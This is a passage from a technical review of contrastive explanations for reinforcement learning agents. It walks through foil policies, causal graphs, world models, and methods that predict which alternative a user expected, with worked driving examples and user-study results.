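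where e(s,a) is the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could still achieve after action a. They calculate it from a model of the environment, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own estimates and can include hazards that the agent has not learned.

The program looks up what the agent does in the highest-ranked states, removes the other actions there from the model, and calculates the ranking again. It classifies a state as safe once even the most dangerous of the remaining choices would meet the safety requirement. In a grid of 196 states, where the agent had to avoid lava surrounded by slippery tiles, the program needed to look up 33 of the agent's decisions to classify 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe. Checking states in random order required looking up nearly all of the decisions.

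Pranger and colleagues also tested drone controllers that other researchers had designed to be safe. In the two windiest settings, the program found 15 and 775 states in which the drone behaved unsafely although it could have stayed safe. This kind of test cannot make the agent look safer than it is, because it checks the agent's actual choices wherever a bad one would be dangerous. But it requires a model of the environment, which may be hard to build for real traffic.

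Beginners may also need to see the worst action. An experienced driver already knows not to accelerate into the car ahead and would learn little from the contrast. Someone new to Pac-Man may not know that ghosts are dangerous unless the player has eaten a power pellet, and seeing a move that ends the game would teach them this quickly. The evidence that beginners would benefit is indirect, since Torrey and Taylor's learners were programs. Huang and colleagues point out that their method relies on users who understand the task well enough to notice when a critical state is missing. A beginner could learn much from the hazards the agent has learned to avoid, but would probably not notice one that it had missed.

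## What changes when the user names the alternative?

If the user names the counterfactual action, the explanation answers the question they had. The second-best and worst actions come from the agent's ranking, and the user may not have considered either. But the user has to think of a useful alternative, which can be hard for someone who doesn't know what the agent can do. Several systems accept alternatives from users, and people who saw these systems' explanations often predicted or diagnosed an agent's behaviour better than people who saw none. Few of the studies let participants choose the alternative, so they mostly show the benefit of seeing an explanation and provide little evidence about the benefit of choosing.

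### Correcting a particular belief

In the driving example, suppose the passenger expected the car to slow down and guesses that it moved right because braking would have been dangerous. Subtracting the Q-values for slowing down from those for moving right gives +2 for lane changes, +2 for speed, +1 for the right-hand lane and 0 for collisions. The 0 means that the agent rated braking as equally safe, so its preference for moving right came from the other three values.

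The passenger would not learn this from either automatic choice. The second-best contrast leaves out braking, and the worst-action contrast, with its 14 points for avoiding a crash, might even strengthen the mistaken guess.

Braking reveals little about the agent's priorities, but it is a good contrast for this passenger because it corrects a false belief. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* advises designers to make sure the alternative matches what the user expected, for example by asking the user to state it.

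However, these figures cover only one step of braking, and the passenger probably meant a longer slowdown. To answer the passenger's question, a program has to simulate several steps.

### Turning the question into a policy

One method, by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, builds a second policy from the user's question and compares it with the agent's own. Their example is an agent crossing a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. The program gives the agent a bonus for following the user's suggestion:

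Q_f(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

Here Q is the agent's own Q-value and Q_I is the bonus, which the program learns in simulation. The agent then chooses actions as usual, but using Q_f instead of Q. The resulting policy is called the foil policy.

In the driving example, slowing down has a Q-value of 7 and moving right 12, so the foil policy will brake only if the bonus exceeds 5. Van der Waa and colleagues also make the bonus fade as the agent gets further from the situation the user asked about. They multiply it by

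w(s_i,s_t) = exp( −(d(s_i,s_t)/σ)² )

where s_t is the original state, s_i a later one and d the distance between them. The designer sets σ. At a distance of σ, the weight is 37%, and at 3σ it is about 0.01%, so by then the foil policy is practically the agent's own again.

Another setting, ε, makes the bonus larger than the shortfall it has to overcome, by a factor of 1 + ε. (The published formula subtracts the rewards in the opposite order. Read literally, it would penalise the user's action whenever the agent's own action earned more.)

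These settings determine for how many steps the program follows the user's suggestion. Suppose the shortfall stays at 5, each step adds 1 to the distance, σ is 3, and each bonus affects only the step it rewards. With ε = 1, the bonus for braking is 10 at first, then 8.9, 6.4 and 3.7. The car brakes for three steps, then returns to its own policy because the bonus has fallen below the shortfall. With ε = 0.1, the bonus is 5.5 and then 4.9, so the car brakes for only one step and the passenger again gets a single deviation.

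Van der Waa and colleagues give two reasons for using a bonus to encourage the agent to follow the user's suggestion rather than forcing it to. The agent can take a different action if this lets it follow more of the suggestion later, and its simulated behaviour still comes from its own way of choosing actions. However, the foil policy may do something the user did not ask for, so the user needs to see the path it took as well as the conclusion.

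The program simulates both policies and translates their paths into terms a user would recognise, such as being in the forest or next to the monster. It then lists the outcomes expected under the agent's policy but not the foil policy, or all the outcomes expected under only one of the two. Since it compares sets of outcomes, it would not distinguish a path that crosses one forest square from one that crosses five.

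In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of ready-made explanations for the grid and chose the one that helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations of whole policies over those of single actions, and more information over less. This suggests that people want alternatives longer than a single action, although van der Waa and colleagues note that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid. The contrastive examples all used the second-best action or policy, and no participant named an alternative. The study also measured preferences, which are a poor guide to what people learn, as earlier sections showed.

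### Comparing the influences on each path

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, do force the agent to take the user's action, or a whole sequence if the user gives one. The agent then continues with its own policy. To explain the difference between the two paths, they train an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward, such as the goal or a flight of stairs:

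U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′,a′)

In one example, a robot goes down around a wall although going up looks shorter. The program averages each predictor along both paths and finds that the stairs have more influence on the upper path. Its explanation is that going up would take the robot near the stairs and that going down feels safer.

Unlike a Q-value, an influence predictor uses the absolute size of the reward, and its "max" is calculated as if every later action heads for the source in question. If the agent loses 1 point for falling down the stairs and γ is 0.5, the value Alabdulkarim and colleagues used in their grid experiment, the influence is 1 for the step onto the stairs, 0.5 one step earlier and 0.25 two steps earlier. The influence therefore measures how close the stairs are, even if the agent would never step on them. The researchers also combined the predictors to work out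 which action the agent would take, and were right 72% of the time. An explanation that cites the stairs may therefore name something that had little effect on the agent's choice.

In a user study, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a goal. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone predicted wrongly, and the first explanation therefore contrasted the agent's path with the one the participant had expected. After that, 86% of those who saw these contrastive explanations predicted both of the next two rounds correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw only the right answer. People who saw average Q-values for the two paths (67%) or a heat map of values (63%) fell in between. The contrastive group's result differed significantly only from that of the group without explanations.

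This is fairly good evidence that people learn from a contrast with what they expected. But only one alternative was possible at each decision, so the study could not show whether people choose useful alternatives.

### Asking in plain language

*TalkToAgent* uses language models to translate a user's question into something a program can simulate. Its test case is an agent that controls the water levels in connected tanks by setting the voltages of two pumps. The user can propose three kinds of alternative:

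- A fixed action, such as holding one pump at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds.
- A style of behaviour, such as "more conservative".
- A different policy, such as switching the pumps between two voltages depending on the water levels.

For a style of behaviour, the language model picks a number α and the program adjusts the agent's original actions a_t accordingly:

b_t = b_{t−1} + α(a_t − b_{t−1})

If the agent raises a voltage from 2 to 6 and keeps it there, an α of 0.3 gives 3.2, 4.0 and 4.6 over the first three steps. An α above 1 produces a more aggressive response. The user may have meant something else by "conservative", such as keeping the tanks further from overflowing, which the formula would not capture.

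The researchers tested the system on 90 questions. With a few examples in its instructions, the best language model, GPT-4.1, assigned 97.5% of them to the right type of explanation, and the smallest model assigned 88.7%. Most errors involved styles of behaviour, such as "keep the same action", which could also count as a fixed action. GPT-4.1 always extracted the details of the request correctly, including a suitable α.

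New policies were harder because a language model had to write code for them. Some of the code crashed, often because it handled lists of numbers incorrectly. Other code ran but did the wrong thing. In one case, it did not always set a pump to its maximum when the water in a tank fell below a certain level, as it was supposed to. A second language model checked the simulated behaviour against the request, and a third suggested corrections. Without these corrections, the system needed more attempts and failed more often, because it tended to repeat the same error.

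The checker may also make mistakes, so a user could get a convincing answer about a policy they did not propose. The researchers wrote the test questions themselves and did not test the system with users, whose questions may be less clear.

### Answering "why not?" from a causal model

A simulation shows what would follow from the user's alternative, but the user may still not understand why one outcome leads to another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) answers "why not" questions from a graph of causes and effects. Its agent plays the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training soldiers and attacking.

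A person draws the graph in advance, showing, for example, that supply depots and barracks help the agent to have more soldiers, who destroy enemy units and buildings. During training, the program learns how large each effect is. When a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the program follows the chain from each action to the rewards and compares the two chains. In one example, the agent has one supply depot, and the model calculates that the agent would need three for barracks to be the better choice. The user learns that the agent is adding supply depots in order to destroy more of the enemy's forces, but the generated sentence leaves out the numbers.

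In one study, 120 people watched five short clips and used menus to ask as many questions as they liked about why the agent had taken an action or why it had not taken another. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know". The average score out of 16 was 10.9 with causal explanations, 9.0 with explanations that named only the relevant variables, and 8.5 with no explanation. Causal explanations did significantly better than both, but the gain was modest, since answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8.

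Participants who asked more questions did not score significantly higher. The study is therefore better evidence for causal explanations than for letting people choose what to ask.

A later paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), identifies a flaw in this approach. The graph models the game, not the agent's policy, so it explains why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. If a poorly trained agent built barracks for no good reason, an explanation based on the graph could still make the choice look justified.

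The newer method also trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state of the game, to imitate the agent. For a "why not" question, the program changes the values in those tests slightly until the tree picks the user's action, and reports what had to change. It also predicts which later action the agent's choice will make possible. For example, the agent trains soldiers now so that it can attack later.

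The tree picked the same action as the agent 97% of the time in StarCraft but only 73% of the time in LunarLander, the spacecraft task. In LunarLander, an explanation based on the tree would often be about a choice the agent did not make.

Ninety people tested both kinds of explanation in three StarCraft scenarios and could again ask any number of questions. The table shows the percentage of predictions they got right.

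| Scenario | No explanation | Causal graph | Graph, tree and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The newer explanations did significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than the causal graph only in the building task, where participants had to choose the action that would best help the agent. An explanation that named the agent's later action may have nearly given them the answer.

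### What would have changed the agent's mind?

A user who disagrees with an agent may want to know how to get it to behave differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the action the user names and shows what the world should have looked like for the agent to take it. This method combines a counterfactual action with the changed states described in the first section.

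An agent with a world model can predict the next state from the current state and an action. Adding a reverse world model lets it also predict the previous state from the next state and an action. If a user asks why the agent did not pick up a cup, the world model predicts the state in which the agent has the cup. The reverse model then works backwards to a state from which the agent would have picked it up, perhaps one with the cup on a different table, and the user can move the cup there.

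Singh and colleagues tested this by showing 70 people a simulated robot that failed to make coffee. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, removed or blocked something. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it, with a one-in-sixteen chance of guessing both. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and one group also saw images of what the robot had expected. That group got 65% right, compared with 27% for the other group.

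| Change to the scene | With expected states | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |

The improvement was large, and participants also reported less mental effort. But the researchers chose the alternative, which was always the action that would have led to the correct result. They also trained the robot in a kitchen that never changed, so that any change would cause it to make mistakes and the expected state would clearly show what was wrong.

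A user's own alternative might be less suitable because, as Singh and colleagues warn, the models may predict poorly if it leads to states the agent rarely visited during training. The approach is also most useful where the user can alter the surroundings, for example by moving a cup for a robot. It is less useful to a passenger in a self-driving car, who can't rearrange the traffic.

### Knowing what to ask for

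To name an alternative, a user has to know what the agent could have done. In the two StarCraft studies, participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions from videos. Only those who passed a test could continue, and they then picked actions from a menu. The results therefore apply to people who already knew the options.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) provides more direct evidence of how people ask questions. It describes a system for searching recordings of an agent. The user specifies the beginning and end of a clip and any constraints on what happens in between, and the system finds matching clips. The system does not change the agent's actions, so it cannot show how useful counterfactuals are.

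In early tests, people could write whatever they wanted, and many of their requests were too vague for the program, such as "The Frog can jump longer". Amitai and colleagues tried templates before settling on drop-down menus.

In a test of the menus for a driving agent, 40 people with no training in logic received about ten minutes of instruction and then answered six multiple-choice questions that required them to match searches with clips or descriptions. On four of the questions, about 90% of participants answered correctly. Most errors came from ignoring the constraints or from confusing a car behind the agent with one in front. A question such as "Why didn't you stay behind that car until the lane was clear?" involves both a position and a constraint, so users may find whole sequences of actions harder to specify than single actions.

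Menus restrict what people can ask. Some ASQ-IT participants wanted to see how the car would react to emergency vehicles or obstacles, which the menus did not offer. A language model can accept such requests, but Amitai and colleagues point out that less constrained questions might reduce performance.

### Impossible and uninformative requests

Even a user who knows the agent's actions may ask for one that is unavailable at that moment, such as moving left from the leftmost lane. *TalkToAgent* instructs its language model to return an error if a user requests a voltage outside the pumps' range. It also rejects requests for some advanced kinds of controller. An error message is better than a simulation of something the user did not ask for, but it would be more helpful if it briefly gave the reason, because the user may not have realised that there was no lane on the left.

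The user may also name an action that is possible but makes no difference. Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that their method may find the same main influences on both paths if the user's action is too similar to the agent's. In the earlier Gopher example, a user might ask why the farmer moved left without firing, even though firing would have changed very little.

A near-duplicate alternative is less of a problem when the user names it than when a program picks it as the second-best action. The program's choice wastes the user's attention on a distinction they never asked about. A user who names a near-duplicate presumably thought the difference would matter, so they learn something useful when the explanation shows that it would not.

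None of these studies reports how often people choose impossible or uninformative alternatives when nobody restricts their options. That figure would help designers decide whether users need a menu.

### Asking only about what one already suspects

A passenger who asks only about braking will learn that it would have been safe but slow. The answer will leave out that speeding up would have risked a crash and that the agent gave up speed for the right-hand lane, because those facts appear only in comparisons with other actions, which the passenger didn't ask for.

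In a related study, Amitai and colleagues asked 13 graduate students to find a fault in a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in a certain lane and a certain position relative to another car, then tried to crash. Eight students searched for clips with ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that HIGHLIGHTS had selected.

One ASQ-IT user became more confident in an incomplete answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. The students who watched selected clips also made better first guesses. After seeing two example videos, four of the five suggested the correct trigger, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users.

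However, searching helped students test their guesses. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first idea, and four of those six improved their score. Four of the eight eventually identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers. Three HIGHLIGHTS viewers abandoned the correct answer, partly because they couldn't find clips to check it. One ASQ-IT user searched for clips with the suspected position but in any lane, a sensible way to try to disprove the idea.

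With so few students, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they suggest that the risk depends on whether users look for evidence against their ideas. These students knew some AI, and an experimenter sat beside them and encouraged them to think aloud. Online participants, by contrast, tend to finish quickly and are hard to motivate to explore, according to Amitai and colleagues. They suggest letting users watch selected clips before searching, so that users can base questions on moments they would not have thought of.

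### Taking the agent's verdict as proof

When the passenger asks about braking, the answer is that moving right scored 5 points more. These scores depend on the agent's rewards, which include nothing for a smooth ride, so a passenger who gets carsick might still have been better off if the car had braked gently and stayed in its lane. Simulating the alternative can reveal an error in the score, but it can't make the agent's rewards match the passenger's preferences.

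One of *TalkToAgent*'s published examples shows how an explanation can be too negative about a user's idea. The user proposes doing the opposite of what the agent did, to stop the water in one tank from first moving in the wrong direction. According to the paper, this immediately reduced the problem in that tank but made it worse in another and lowered overall performance. The full answer in the appendix says that the change amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks. A user who read only this answer would not learn that the idea had reduced the problem in the tank they wanted to fix.

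Some evidence suggests that explanations can increase trust without showing that the agent deserves it. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, contrastive explanations made people trust the system more and feel more confident that it was correct. The paper warns that giving explanations carries risks. In Singh and colleagues' study, people who saw the expected states reported more trust, although the robot had failed in every scenario. But Madumal and colleagues found no significant effect on trust.

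None of these studies tested whether people give up a good idea because the agent rated it poorly. An experiment could test this by including cases where the participant's alternative is better than the agent's choice, then checking whether participants still defend their alternative after seeing the explanation. Some people may instead resist the agent's rating, since participants in one experiment disliked being corrected after entering their own choice.

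A designer can make the verdict easier to question by reporting consequences separately from the agent's score. The passenger could learn that braking would have been equally safe and added, say, 20 seconds to the journey. They could then decide for themselves whether a smoother ride was worth the delay.

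## Can the system predict the alternative a user has in mind?

Instead of asking the user for an alternative, a system can use a model of what people expect to pick the action the user most probably had in mind, even if the agent ranks that action low. The only experiment found that compares sources of alternatives was about recommending exercise. People who saw predicted alternatives learned the most, but their lead over people who saw random ones was small and uncertain. Researchers have also built models of what users expect from robots and smart homes, but their tests do not show whether an explanation of a single decision works better with a predicted alternative.

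To choose the predicted alternative b, the program ranks the actions by probability instead of Q-value:

b = argmax P(a | s, a*) over all actions in A except a*,

where P(a | s, a*) is the probability that the user had action a in mind, given the state s and the agent's choice a*. Suppose that 100 passengers ask why the car in the driving example moved right. Of these, 55 are thinking of slowing down, 25 of moving left, 15 of idling and 5 of speeding up. A program that knew these invented numbers would choose slowing down, which the agent ranks third, and would answer the question that 55 passengers had. The second-best action would suit 25. Even with perfect knowledge of the group, 45 passengers would get an answer to somebody else's question.

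### How people work out an unstated alternative

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks over other places. Besch and Gerstenberg use this story to introduce an experiment on how listeners work out which alternative a questioner has in mind.

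Besch and Gerstenberg wrote 15 short vignettes, with three versions of each of five scenarios, and divided 200 people into four groups. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three contrasts the questioner meant. The other three groups judged the corresponding events without seeing the question. For each of the 45 options, the researchers compared the percentage of people who chose it as the intended contrast with the percentage who chose it in each of the other groups.

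| What the other group judged | Correlation with the inferred contrast | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| What could have happened instead | .82 | 67% |
| What was closest to what happened | .62 | 37% |
| What could happen next (before learning what happened) | .58 | 33% |

The three judgments are closely correlated. For example, what people thought could happen next had a correlation of .86 with what they later thought could have happened instead. But when Besch and Gerstenberg put all three into one model, the hindsight judgment was clearly the best predictor, and closeness added little.

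Hindsight matters because the listener learns something from the event itself. In one version of the window scenario, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. A reader might expect Frank to act, but after learning that Sally opened the window, the reader can infer that she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour. The most natural alternative is then that Sally could have turned on the air conditioning.

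A passenger in the car may likewise expect it to brake until it moves right. The passenger can then see that it is overtaking and may wonder why it didn't overtake on the left. A program that predicted the alternative from the road alone would still predict braking. The probability above therefore depends on a* as well as s.

### Close for the agent, but not for the user

These results weaken the case for using the second-best action to guess which alternative the user meant. Moving left and moving right have similar Q-values but put the car two lanes apart. Even people's own judgments of closeness predicted the intended contrast less well than their judgments of what could have happened instead.

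Philosophical accounts of contrast don't single out the second-best action either. Miller quotes Lipton's requirement that the fact and the foil have a largely similar history. All five actions in the driving example meet this requirement because they start from the same state.

Sometimes the second-best action will match what the user expected, but for a different reason. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest studying the role of norms, because other psychologists have argued that people prefer alternatives that conform to norms. Where traffic keeps to the right, drivers are generally supposed to overtake on the left. A passenger who knows this might well ask why the car didn't move left, which is also the agent's second choice.

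Chess provides some evidence that an agent's ranking predicts human choices poorly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the move a person would make rather than the best move. Each was trained on players of a different skill level. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when a network trained on strong players (rated 1900) predicted the moves of much weaker ones (rated 1100). The conventional engines Stockfish and Leela, which look for the best move, were no more accurate than this at any skill level tested. The paper compares only the engines' first choices with people's moves and does not use Maia for explanations, but a similar model of human drivers could suggest what a passenger would have done.

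Large language models might be an easier way to guess the alternative. Besch and Gerstenberg gave four of them the same vignettes, 50 times each. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent answer matched the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 vignettes, and GPT-5.2's did in 10. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched it in 6 and 5, while random guessing would average 5.

The models did worse at reflecting how much people disagreed. Besch and Gerstenberg measured this with cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives high probability to the answers people chose. Splitting the probability evenly among three options always gives ln 3, or about 1.10. Llama scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75, both worse than an even split, probably because they kept repeating one answer when people were divided. Newer models may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may need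 to state the contrast they mean.

Predicting the alternative would also be harder in an open-ended conversation than in this test. The experiment offered three ready-made contrasts, and participants assumed that the questioner knew as much about the scene as they did. A passenger may not have noticed a lorry that the car's sensors detected. The passenger may also mean "why now, rather than after that van has passed?", and the driving table has no action for waiting until the van passes.

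### A model of what laypeople would choose

Buçinca and colleagues built a complete system that predicts an alternative and explains why the AI's choice is better. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who is not very active, likes indoor and group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates. The system predicted that many people would choose resistance training, and explained that resistance training may build muscle better but pilates does more for flexibility.

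The system scores each exercise y for a person x by adding up how well it fits:

f(x,y) = Σ w_c g_c(x,y)

Each g_c measures one aspect of the fit, such as whether the exercise is too intense or improves flexibility, and the weight w_c is the importance of that aspect. Buçinca and colleagues estimated expert weights from a kinesiologist's 322 comparisons between exercises, and lay weights from 100 choices made by 20 people without help. Each choice of one exercise over six others gave six comparisons, or 600 in total.

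The predicted alternative q is the exercise with the highest score under the lay weights, excluding the AI's choice p. The contrast step then compares the two exercises under the expert weights w_c:

Δ_c = w_c g_c(x,p) − w_c g_c(x,q)

This is the same subtraction as in a reward difference explanation, but it uses aspects of fit instead of kinds of reward. The language model GPT-4 turns the result into a few sentences.

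The lay weights affect which alternative the system picks, but not how it explains the difference. If people choose resistance training because they overrate muscle-building, the system only reports where pilates is better or worse according to the expert, and doesn't detect that reason.

Given two exercises, the lay model correctly predicted which one a person preferred 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any single model can predict them.

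Because averaging partly cancelled out individual mistakes, the lay model picked the right exercise 60% of the time, twice as often as the average person it had learned from. When the model's first choice matched the expert's, the system used the model's second choice as the alternative. This happened for 60% of the 50 new characters in a check. The statement that "many people" would choose an exercise therefore often referred to the model's second choice.

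### Did predicted alternatives help people learn?

In the main experiment, 628 people answered five questions without help, then 14 practice questions, then another five without help. Each of the five groups saw something different during practice. The table shows each group's average share of correct answers on the last five questions, adjusted for scores on the first five.

| During practice | Later score without help |
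|---|---|
| AI's choice compared with a predicted alternative | 0.47 |
| AI's choice compared with the person's own, entered first | 0.43 |
| AI's choice compared with a random alternative | 0.41 |
| AI's choice with a one-sided explanation | 0.39 |
| No AI | 0.32 |

The one-sided explanation listed the advantages of the AI's choice without mentioning any other exercise. People who saw predicted alternatives did significantly better than people who saw this explanation (p = 0.02). The difference was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five.

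The evidence that the prediction itself helped is weaker, because its advantage over random alternatives was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise would meet some of the person's needs, so it was still worth considering. A good prediction could matter more in medicine, where a random treatment might be useless or harmful. In the driving example, one in four random alternatives would be to speed up into the car ahead.

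Predicted alternatives did not differ significantly from the ones people entered themselves. This is surprising at first, because a person's own answer is exactly the alternative they had in mind. However, people who entered their own alternatives also saw the explanation after deciding, unlike the other groups. When they had already chosen the AI's exercise, the system gave them a one-sided explanation, so they saw fewer contrasts. The result suggests that a system might skip asking users without losing much, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

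No group saw the AI's second-best choice, but Buçinca and colleagues checked how often it matched the predicted alternative. Across ten sets of 100 fictional people, the two matched 62.7% of the time, so a designer who used the second-best choice in this task would often have shown the same contrast.

This overlap would make it hard to compare the second-best and predicted alternatives directly. A random alternative differs from the predicted one five times out of six, and the use of random alternatives was associated with a 6-point difference in learning. If a second-best alternative that differs from the predicted one is no more useful than a random one that does, the expected difference would be less than 3 points. An experiment would need far more participants to detect it, or would have to use only cases where the second-best and predicted alternatives differ.

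### Following the AI and being corrected by it

The AI in the experiment was wrong on 4 of the 14 practice questions. On those questions, people with AI help answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Predicted alternatives did not reduce this overreliance. With them, people followed the wrong suggestion 58% of the time, the same as with a one-sided explanation. The rates for random and user-entered alternatives were 54% and 59%, neither significantly different from 58%.

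The experiment's design may explain part of this. When the AI was wrong, the system compared its suggestion with an even worse exercise, which made the suggestion look good. Comparing it with the correct exercise might have helped people notice the mistake, but a system that could identify the correct exercise would have suggested it.

People who rejected the AI's suggestion were also more likely to choose the exercise shown as the alternative than similar people who had seen a one-sided explanation. This happened about as often with random alternatives as with predicted ones. Mentioning an alternative may therefore make it seem more reasonable, even if the system says that many people choose it by mistake.

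People who were corrected after entering their own choice felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI (a measure that included trust) than people who saw a predicted alternative before deciding. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this because earlier studies had found that people dislike receiving AI advice after making a decision. As with COViz, the ratings did not reflect how much people learned.

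### Learning a task is different from understanding an agent

The participants learned which exercises suit which people. Their scores measured agreement with an expert, not whether they could predict the AI, including its mistakes. Someone who wants to understand a driving agent needs to know what it will do, even when it drives badly. An explanation that teaches people to drive well could mislead them about a poor agent.

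The alternative a user has in mind may also differ from what they would do themselves. Buçinca and colleagues predicted people's own choices, which is useful for correcting their mistakes. But a passenger who would always brake behind a slow car may know from experience that their self-driving car usually overtakes on the left. If it overtakes on the right, the passenger will probably want to know why it didn't move left, whereas a model of the passenger's own driving would predict braking.

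The experiment measured learning only at the end of one session, with a simulated AI whose errors the researchers controlled. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking learned more from predicted alternatives (0.52) than those who scored low (0.42), a difference the overall average doesn't show. Buçinca and colleagues suggest fitting a model to each user, which might help most where people disagree.

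### Predicting expectations from context

A smart home can often guess what a user expected from its own records. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, describe a method for homes and offices that follow rules such as "if the meeting room is occupied, turn the status light orange". When a user asks about an action, the program scores the rules that would have done something else. It uses four clues:

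- How many conditions the rule shares with the one that fired, as a fraction of all the conditions in either rule. The user may have thought that the other rule's conditions were met.
- Whether the user wrote the rule.
- How often the rule has fired.
- How often the system has explained it before.

In their example, Alice sees people leaving a meeting and wonders why the light outside the room is still orange. A few people are still inside. She expected green, and the program has three candidates:

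| Rule | Shared conditions | Alice wrote it | Times fired | Times explained | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green if the room is free | 0.333 | 1 | 65 | 3 | 0.830 |
| Blue if rain is expected at lunch | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.356 |
| Off in the evening | 0 | 1 | 90 | 0 | 0.450 |

To combine the clues, the program puts the columns on a common scale and constructs two hypothetical rules, one with the best value in every column and one with the worst. A candidate's final score is d_worst / (d_worst + d_best), where d_worst is its distance from the worst rule and d_best is its distance from the best. The green light has the highest score, so the program explains that the light is orange instead of green because it detected people in the room.

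In a second example, Alice's colleague Bob asks about the same orange light. He wrote the rule about rain, and Herbold and colleagues report that the program correctly predicts that he expected blue. Changing only the owner in Alice's table would not produce this result, because green would still score higher, at 0.55 to 0.50. The prediction for Bob must also depend on different values for the other clues, such as how often the system has explained each rule to him.

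Herbold and colleagues invented the counts in Alice's table, gave the clues equal weight, and tested the program on four cases they wrote themselves. They also decided what Alice and Bob expected. The examples show that the method can run, but not how often it would be right about real users.

Some of the clues would carry over to a trained agent. A car could record what it has done in front of each passenger, and someone who has seen it brake behind ten slow vehicles has good reason to expect it to brake again. Conditions are harder to compare because a neural network has no list of rules. The designer would need another way to decide which past situations were similar.

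### Choosing demonstrations that contradict expectations

A robot can also predict what people expect and use that to decide what to show them. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how people work out an agent's rewards by watching it (inverse reinforcement learning). What a viewer learns depends on what else they thought the agent might do.

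In one example, a delivery robot loses 1 point for each action and 3 for driving through mud. It first takes two extra actions to avoid a patch of mud. A viewer who compares this with the direct route can conclude that mud is at least as bad as two actions, but it could be much worse. In the next scene, avoiding the mud would take four extra actions. A viewer who now thinks mud is terrible expects the robot to go around again. Instead, the robot drives straight through, which shows that mud is no worse than four actions.

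Each comparison puts a limit on the rewards. If w is the list of reward weights, and μ counts how often a path earns or loses each kind of reward, then the path the robot takes must be at least as good as the one the viewer expected:

w · (μ_taken − μ_expected) ≥ 0

For the first scene, this gives −w_mud + 2w_action ≥ 0. With w_action = −1, w_mud is at most −2. The second scene gives w_mud − 4w_action ≥ 0, so w_mud is at least −4. The true value of −3 lies between these limits.

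The usual method generates only alternatives with a single deviation, like those discussed earlier. Lee and colleagues object that people rarely imagine such paths. In the second scene, one of these alternatives avoids the mud at first and then drives through it, which would not make sense under any set of rewards. A viewer who thinks mud carries a large penalty imagines a robot that avoids it all the way.

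Lee and colleagues' program keeps track of the reward weights a viewer might still believe in. To find the paths the viewer might expect, it samples some of these weights and works out the best path for each. It then picks the demonstration that would rule out the most of the remaining beliefs, updates its model of the viewer, and repeats. This assumes that viewers plan perfectly for whatever rewards they believe in, and that each demonstration teaches them what the model predicts.

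Lee and colleagues tested the program on 216 people, who watched demonstrations and then predicted the robot's path in new scenes. On difficult scenes, people who had watched the program's demonstrations were right 44% of the time, compared with 37% for demonstrations chosen using one-action departures. On easy scenes they did worse, at 83% compared with 90%. The overall difference was not significant, and the program's demonstrations took more mental effort. The researchers suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected.

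The model of the viewer was better at predicting which scenes people would find difficult. It rated a scene as harder when fewer of the viewer's possible beliefs led to the right path. People correctly predicted the robot's path in 86% of the scenes rated easy, 71% of those rated medium and 40% of those rated hard. This suggests that the model partly captured people's expectations, although using it to choose demonstrations brought no overall benefit.

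### Updating the model as the user learns

A model of the user can become wrong if the user misses the point of a demonstration. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) addresses this by testing people during the teaching. The program stores many possible beliefs about the robot's rewards, each with a weight. When a person predicts a path, the program lowers the weight of beliefs that don't fit the answer. For example, someone who predicts a four-action detour around the mud probably still thinks that crossing the mud is at least as bad as taking four actions. The program uses the updated beliefs to predict which alternatives the person will consider next, and chooses further demonstrations and tests based on those predictions.

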